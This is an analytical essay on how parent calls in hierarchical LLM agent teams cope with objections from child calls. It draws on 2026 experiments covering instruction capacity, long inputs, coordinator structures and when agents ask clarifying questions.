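When forty fitters report the same bad batch of motors, the manager has one decision to make. Shared causes are probably even more common among child calls, which are often identical and get their instructions from the same parent. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites the largest study of multi-agent system failures, which traced most failures to faulty specifications and misalignment between agents rather than to a lack of supervision. If the root puts the wrong table name in its instructions, all 1,000 leaves may report a problem, and one correction will fix it for all of them.

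The root-load formula doesn't capture this, because it treats *p* and *q* as fixed. A mistake by the root can raise both to 1, since every leaf runs into the mistake and no middle call can fix it. The root of the tree with 1,000 leaves then receives 1,000 objections instead of nine, far more than it can read separately. If the middle calls combine them into ten reports that the same table is missing, the root can deal with them quickly.

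The parent still has to establish that the reports have the same cause. Ten children may all report a "missing table" when each lacks a different table. The parent can test this with little compute by correcting the instruction and rerunning five of the children before the rest. If the correction works for only 60% of the children, there is about an 8% chance that all five will succeed.

Children that are copies of one model may also all misunderstand an instruction in the same way. If 100 of them object to it, the last 99 objections therefore add little to the first, whereas independent objections from 100 people would probably mean that something is wrong with the instruction.

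Software can reuse some rulings automatically. Ought proposes saving each worker's response and reusing it whenever an identical workspace comes up. In an example from Ought (2018) using the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, saved responses from evaluating two small expressions were enough to automate the evaluation of all later ones. But evaluating an expression means applying the same few rules repeatedly, and objections to an unfamiliar task would repeat less often.

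### Children that have stopped

A fitter can wait for an answer and then continue from where she stopped. In Ought's basic scheme, a child finishes when it objects, so the parent has to send the corrected instruction to a new child. If the first child found the problem near the end of its subtask, most of its work may be lost.

Designers can avoid this. Ought suggests storing a child's state so that its parent can return to it as often as needed, and Vstorm's tool keeps the child waiting for a reply. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a new message can resume a finished child with its earlier context intact, according to a guide on claudefa.st.

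Storing a child involves no wages, so a long wait is less of a problem than it is for a fitter, unless a person or another subtask needs the result. But the child's information may go out of date. If a child stops to ask about a table and another child renames the table in the meantime, the first child's context still contains the old name when it resumes. Ought would mark a workspace as "stale" when something it depends on changes, so that a worker revisits it. A change to the root's instructions could make every call below it stale, which means 1,110 calls in the tree with 1,000 leaves.

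Some parents cannot reply early even when a child can wait. A summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev describes an Anthropic research system in which the lead agent waits for its children to finish before it continues. In a system like this, the children's objections arrive together, and the lead agent cannot correct a bad instruction while the children are still following it.

A child that can neither ask nor wait may guess. This is default delegation, and the parent may see only a normal-looking result. A low number of objections could mean that the instructions were good or that the children were guessing.

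### Remedies that carry over

Extra calls can sort the objections before the parent reads them. If ten sorting calls each read 80 objections, group them by cause and return a page of 1,500 tokens, the parent reads 15,000 tokens instead of all 800 objections. Like human gatekeepers, sorting calls may miss hard problems that look easy. They can also miss patterns. If ten children report the same rare fault and each report goes to a different sorting call, each call will treat it as an isolated case.

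Ordinary code can catch some of these patterns. *LLM-as-Code* recommends that code keep track of a task and call the model only where the task needs judgment. For example, a program could count how many objections mention the same file without using any of the parent's context. Code can also apply rationing rules. In Patel's design, an urgent question can interrupt the parent, while a child with a moderately urgent question continues on a default path until the parent gets to it.

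Making subtasks more self-contained reduces both the objection rate and the pass-up share. Halving the objection rate halves the load on the root at any depth. Halving the pass-up share from 30% to 15% reduces the load from 9 to about 2 at depth three, and from 27 to about 3 at depth four. In a deep tree, keeping related subtasks in the same branch may therefore be better than making every instruction a little clearer.

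Self-contained subtasks need more background, and *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the parent often has to repeat the same information to many children. Giving 2,000 tokens of background to each of 1,000 leaves uses 2 million tokens. The parent also has to choose the background carefully, since children in *AOrchestra* (2026) did better with selected information than with none or with the parent's whole context.

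When many children object, the parent can replace the decomposition, just as Galbraith's managers replace a schedule that needs too many patches. Suppose 12 of 20 children object for different reasons, and each corrected instruction has a one-in-three chance of working. Fixing all 12 will take about 36 more calls. If the parent can find a new decomposition in which each call has a 90% chance of working, starting again with 20 children will take about 22 calls, even though this discards eight good results.

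But if the 12 objections have one cause, a single correction followed by 12 reruns is better. The parent should therefore count distinct causes, not objections, when deciding whether to start again. It may also be wise to have a fresh call replan from the task and the objections, without seeing the old plan, because a parent with its earlier reasoning still in context might split the task in much the same way.

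### Is overload likely?

The best reason to expect overload is that trees are most useful for tasks too big for one call, and the root probably cannot hold the whole of such a task either. In simulations for *OrchBench* (2026), the quality advantage of splitting work among agents almost disappeared when the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Such a root will struggle if it receives many objections that are new, different and linked. Eighty objections form 3,160 pairs, and the answers to any pair might conflict. Copies and sorting calls each receive only some of the objections, and summaries leave out details that may turn out to matter. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) similarly argues that centralized systems usually fail because the central agent loses track of the overall plan, not because the agents lack tools.

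The best reason to doubt that overload will be common is that most objections may be easier than this. With the example's numbers, only nine objections reach the root even in a tree with 1,000 leaves, and if many more did, they would often share a single cause. Galbraith's conclusion also requires capacity to grow more slowly than exceptions, but when objections are unrelated, a designer can add as much capacity as the budget allows almost immediately.

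The argument against overload seems stronger for tasks that split cleanly, such as checking 1,000 unrelated contracts for a missing signature. Overload is a more serious risk when the parts depend on each other, as they do in a large computer program. Even then, it may not produce a visible backlog, because a parent call can answer every objection in its context. The effect may be closer to what happened in Huang's appeals courts, where every case got a decision but the judges probably gave each one less thought.

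## What experiments with language models show

No published experiment seems to have varied how many objections a parent call receives and measured how well it decides them. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models judge other agents' reports, handle many items in one call, read long inputs, or coordinate a team.

### Judging subordinates' reports

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models in senior roles. In one test, a model acted as area chair for a machine-learning conference. It read a real submission, the authors' reply and four model-written reviews, then recommended whether to accept the paper. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it. Another model call, acting as program chair, made the final decision.

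The final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of those 48 percentage points. This effect was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

A smaller test, with 30 papers and four models, varied the size of the majority. Decisions followed the vague majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% when it was three to one, and 62% when it was four to one. If parent calls behave similarly, ten children repeating a weak objection could outweigh one child with a good objection. But the total number of reviews grew with the majority, so the test cannot separate the two effects. It also stopped at five reviews, and the reviewers could not answer questions.

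Telling the models to weigh arguments instead of counting votes reduced how often they followed the majority, from 48% to 28%. It also reduced their agreement with a detailed majority that supported the conference's decision, from 99% to 91%. The extra layer of review changed little, since the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases under the ordinary instructions.

The models did much better when they could check a claim. In another test, they judged US Supreme Court cases in which one lawyer's argument contained a false statement about the case's history, but they also had the correct record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false statement as true. Some models may have memorized the real cases, but the result suggests that a parent can handle an objection such as "this table does not exist" if it can look at the database.

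Models were worse at passing on other people's caveats. They wrote reports for British parliamentary inquiries from evidence in which certain claims carried two limitations, such as a small sample. When a report cited one of these claims, it dropped both limitations 47% of the time. This figure is rough, because three human readers' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. If three middle calls each kept a detail 53% of the time, the detail would reach the root 15% of the time, compared with 73% in the earlier example.

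### Many items in one call

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used a test called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included only 68% of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined more steadily. A parent that declines like o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 50 objections well, with no sign that it would fail at 200.

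These limits have since risen considerably. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, which sells monitoring software, describes a rerun of the test on four models from 2026. All four included every word from lists of 500, so Arize made the lists longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at about 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000.

However, including a word is much easier than deciding an objection. GPT-5.5 did far worse when the instructions constrained the whole text. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it followed them all less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

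Most of this decline occurs because each added rule brings another small chance of failure. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, will follow all seven only 48% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, with little sign that particular pairs of rules interfered. But these success rates cover only sets of rules that a single text could satisfy. A parent may receive two incompatible objections and would then have to choose between them.

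Tasks where each item needs a small judgment are a closer match to reading objections. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model got right when given them one at a time. With fewer than 50 items, average success was above 60% on every task except arithmetic. It fell noticeably beyond 200 items, and at 2,000 it was below 20%.

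These scores understate how well the models would decide separate objections, because one wrong item can spoil a total. A model that is right about each item 99.9% of the time will get all of 1,000 items right only 37% of the time, but a parent with the same accuracy would decide about 999 of 1,000 objections correctly. Still, many failures involved more than one wrong item. In a version where 12 of the cheaper models also listed their answer for each item, failed runs averaged from about 5 to 117 wrong items, depending on the model.

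The number of items mattered more than their length. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the length of each item, success rates hardly changed. If objections were shortened so that a parent could read 800 of them instead of 80, the parent might therefore do worse, because it would have ten times as many to consider.

The models also rarely reported having too much to do. Of 4,620 runs, 171 left out some of the items, and only 27 of those included a suggestion to work in batches, so a designer would have to set the batch size in advance. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes a system that already sends objections in batches, with small models escalating uncertain cases to one larger model. The counting results suggest keeping such batches to a few dozen.

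The order of the items can matter too. In a later experiment, reported in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked 15 models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 items. The correct label applied to 55% of them. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders of the same items. Models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first. The researchers examined the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers and found that in 72% of them, the model had mainly discussed items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200.

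A parent judging whether most objections share a cause could make the same mistake. If the first 30 objections mention a missing table, it may conclude that the table explains the other 170. Shuffling the objections would probably help, since random reordering had little effect in the earlier counting study. But the models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item, so some had little chance to examine every item. Giving one model a limit five times as high let it finish more often but did not remove the effect of order.

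### Long inputs

The best models can now find one fact in a long text fairly easily. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a leading model found the current payments contract in a codebase that also contained four misleading alternatives, at every length tested up to about 280,000 tokens. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), the recall of five other models stayed nearly perfect up to a limit between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Close to their limits, models never invented a missing fact but often refused to answer, which is easier for a designer to notice than a bad decision.

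In *LEAPS* (2026), models' recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they did worse on tasks that required following a chain of changes, where missing one step makes the answer wrong. A parent has to follow such a chain when one child renames a table, another moves it, and a third then reports it missing.

The number of connections among entries also affects how well models perform. According to *Recursive Language Models* (2025), leading models could reliably find single items in more than a million tokens but struggled at far shorter lengths when the answer depended on almost every line. GPT-5 began to fail at still shorter lengths when the task involved almost every pair of entries. This supports the earlier concern about linked objections.

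Extra text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer inputs shortened it by 50%. In a test on 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. Huang's overloaded judges may have done something similar. Losing accuracy on harder problems is bad for a root call, which receives the objections that the calls below couldn't settle. However, the extra text in this experiment was not a set of objections, and a model might reason differently about text it has to answer.

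### Coordinators, single models and direct contact

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. One kind of team had a coordinator, another let agents talk directly to each other, a third had both features, and in the fourth the agents worked independently. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and total amount of computation.

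The best structure depended on the task. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Letting agents contact each other directly raised scores on web browsing by 9%.

Coordinators also limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator, which could check work before combining it. Removing a busy coordinator might therefore speed up a team but let more errors through. These experiments don't show how often the coordinator was overloaded. Splitting a fixed computation budget among a team also leaves less for each agent, which could lower the team's score even if the coordinator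 wasn't overloaded.

Coordination mostly stopped helping when a single agent scored above about 45%. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on data-analysis tasks. Adding an orchestrator reduced accuracy in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the single agent scored above 45%, and increased accuracy in 17 of the 18 where the single agent scored 45% or less. Part of the gain came on tasks that the single agent had answered without using any tools. On these, the orchestrator may have helped by making the model do some work before answering, rather than by dividing the work well.

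A coordinator that is the only link between workers can have a lot to read. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a team in which nine workers communicate only through an orchestrator. Each report can be up to 64,000 characters, or about 16,000 tokens. Nine maximum-length reports would take up 144,000 tokens, more than the 120,000 that the parent in the earlier example had free.

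Direct contact avoids this but can overload everyone else. *s³* (2026) points out that if each of *N* agents sends a message to all the others, the team has *N*(*N* − 1) messages to read. With 80 agents, that is 6,320 messages. Each agent has to read 79 of them, so every child in effect gets the load that the parent had before.

Agents that talk directly may also fail to combine what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one agent had pointed to the right one. Groups using the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. This result favours having a parent call combine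 the facts, as long as they all fit in its context and the children report them.

Another option is to give the agents a shared record. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents take tasks from a common list and post their results and corrections where the others can read them. An agent can start work that depends on another's results without waiting for a coordinator to relay them. Two agents built a simulated games console in 20.9 minutes, and one agent took 27.0. This shows a benefit from working in parallel, but not how much time the shared record saved over using a coordinator.

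### Larger teams

In a separate Anthropic experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents each built a computer game. The share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell as teams grew, especially with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

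Newer models completed most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files, which is close to Galbraith's remedy of self-contained tasks. Sonnet 5 did so even though its agents shared more files. Naming one agent as chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference. All the games were poor, even when the agents completed most of their changes.

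*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), by contrast, reports almost constant quality as teams using GPT-4.1-mini grew from 8 to 64 agents with fixed roles, and again from 64 to 256 when agents organized themselves. In the team of 256, about 45% of the agents chose not to take part, leaving about 140 at work. The result shows that a large team need not overload itself, especially if agents with nothing to add stay quiet. It doesn't show what would happen if all 256 sent objections to one parent.

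A coordinator can also fail without receiving too many messages. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a main agent that planned to wait up to two hours for its sub-agents when the whole task had a 40-minute limit. The deadline passed before they finished the required work. In other runs, a sub-agent failed and the main agent neither retried the work nor gave it to another. The main agent may have had plenty of free context, even though an unanswered problem can look like a sign of overload. Giving it more context alone wouldn't solve the problem.

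### Do children object too rarely or too often?

The load on a parent also depends on how readily its children ask for help. In most experiments on this, agents question a user, not a parent call. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent with incomplete instructions for filtering bank transactions asked which company to look for and where to write the results. Those questions would make a useful objection from a child to its parent in a tree.

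Models differ widely in when they ask questions, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which summarizes earlier tests on 285 tasks with missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions. A limit on questions, like the limit of three in Vstorm's example, might therefore reduce performance only slightly if the child asks its most important questions first.

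An agent can also proceed without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that state an assumption and continue from agents that show no sign of noticing the problem. Both count as default delegation, but a stated assumption gives the parent something to check. If one child writes "I assumed the prices were in dollars", the parent can much more easily find a conflict with another that used cents.

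*CLEAT* (2026) reports on a model trained to decide when to ask a question. The model asked about 85.6% of unclear instructions and missed the other 14.4%. Its decision about whether to ask was right for 83.95% of all instructions, clear and unclear. If half the instructions were clear, it must have asked needlessly on 17.7% of the clear ones, or on about 23% if only a fifth were clear.

Suppose the 1,000 leaves of the earlier tree behaved like this model, and 100 of them had unclear instructions. They would ask roughly 86 necessary questions and 159 needless ones, so almost two-thirds of the questions would be needless. If only ten leaves had unclear instructions, that share would rise to about 95%. Making the instructions clearer reduces the number of questions, but it also gives a parent less reason to take any particular question seriously.

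The root would still have room for the questions in either case. With 100 unclear instructions and middle calls that pass up 30% of the questions they receive, about 22 of the 245 questions would reach the root. If the middle calls answered all the unnecessary ones themselves, only about eight would. They should often be able to, because the answer to an unnecessary question is usually already in the child's instructions. *LHAW* (2026) classifies a question as unnecessary on this basis.

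The 14 unclear instructions that produced no question could do more harm, since the parent would receive 14 results based on guesses. These guesses may not be independent. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents using the same model chose the same name for their branch of the code. If the 14 children guess alike, their results may agree and still be wrong, and a parent that looks for conflicts between them will find none.
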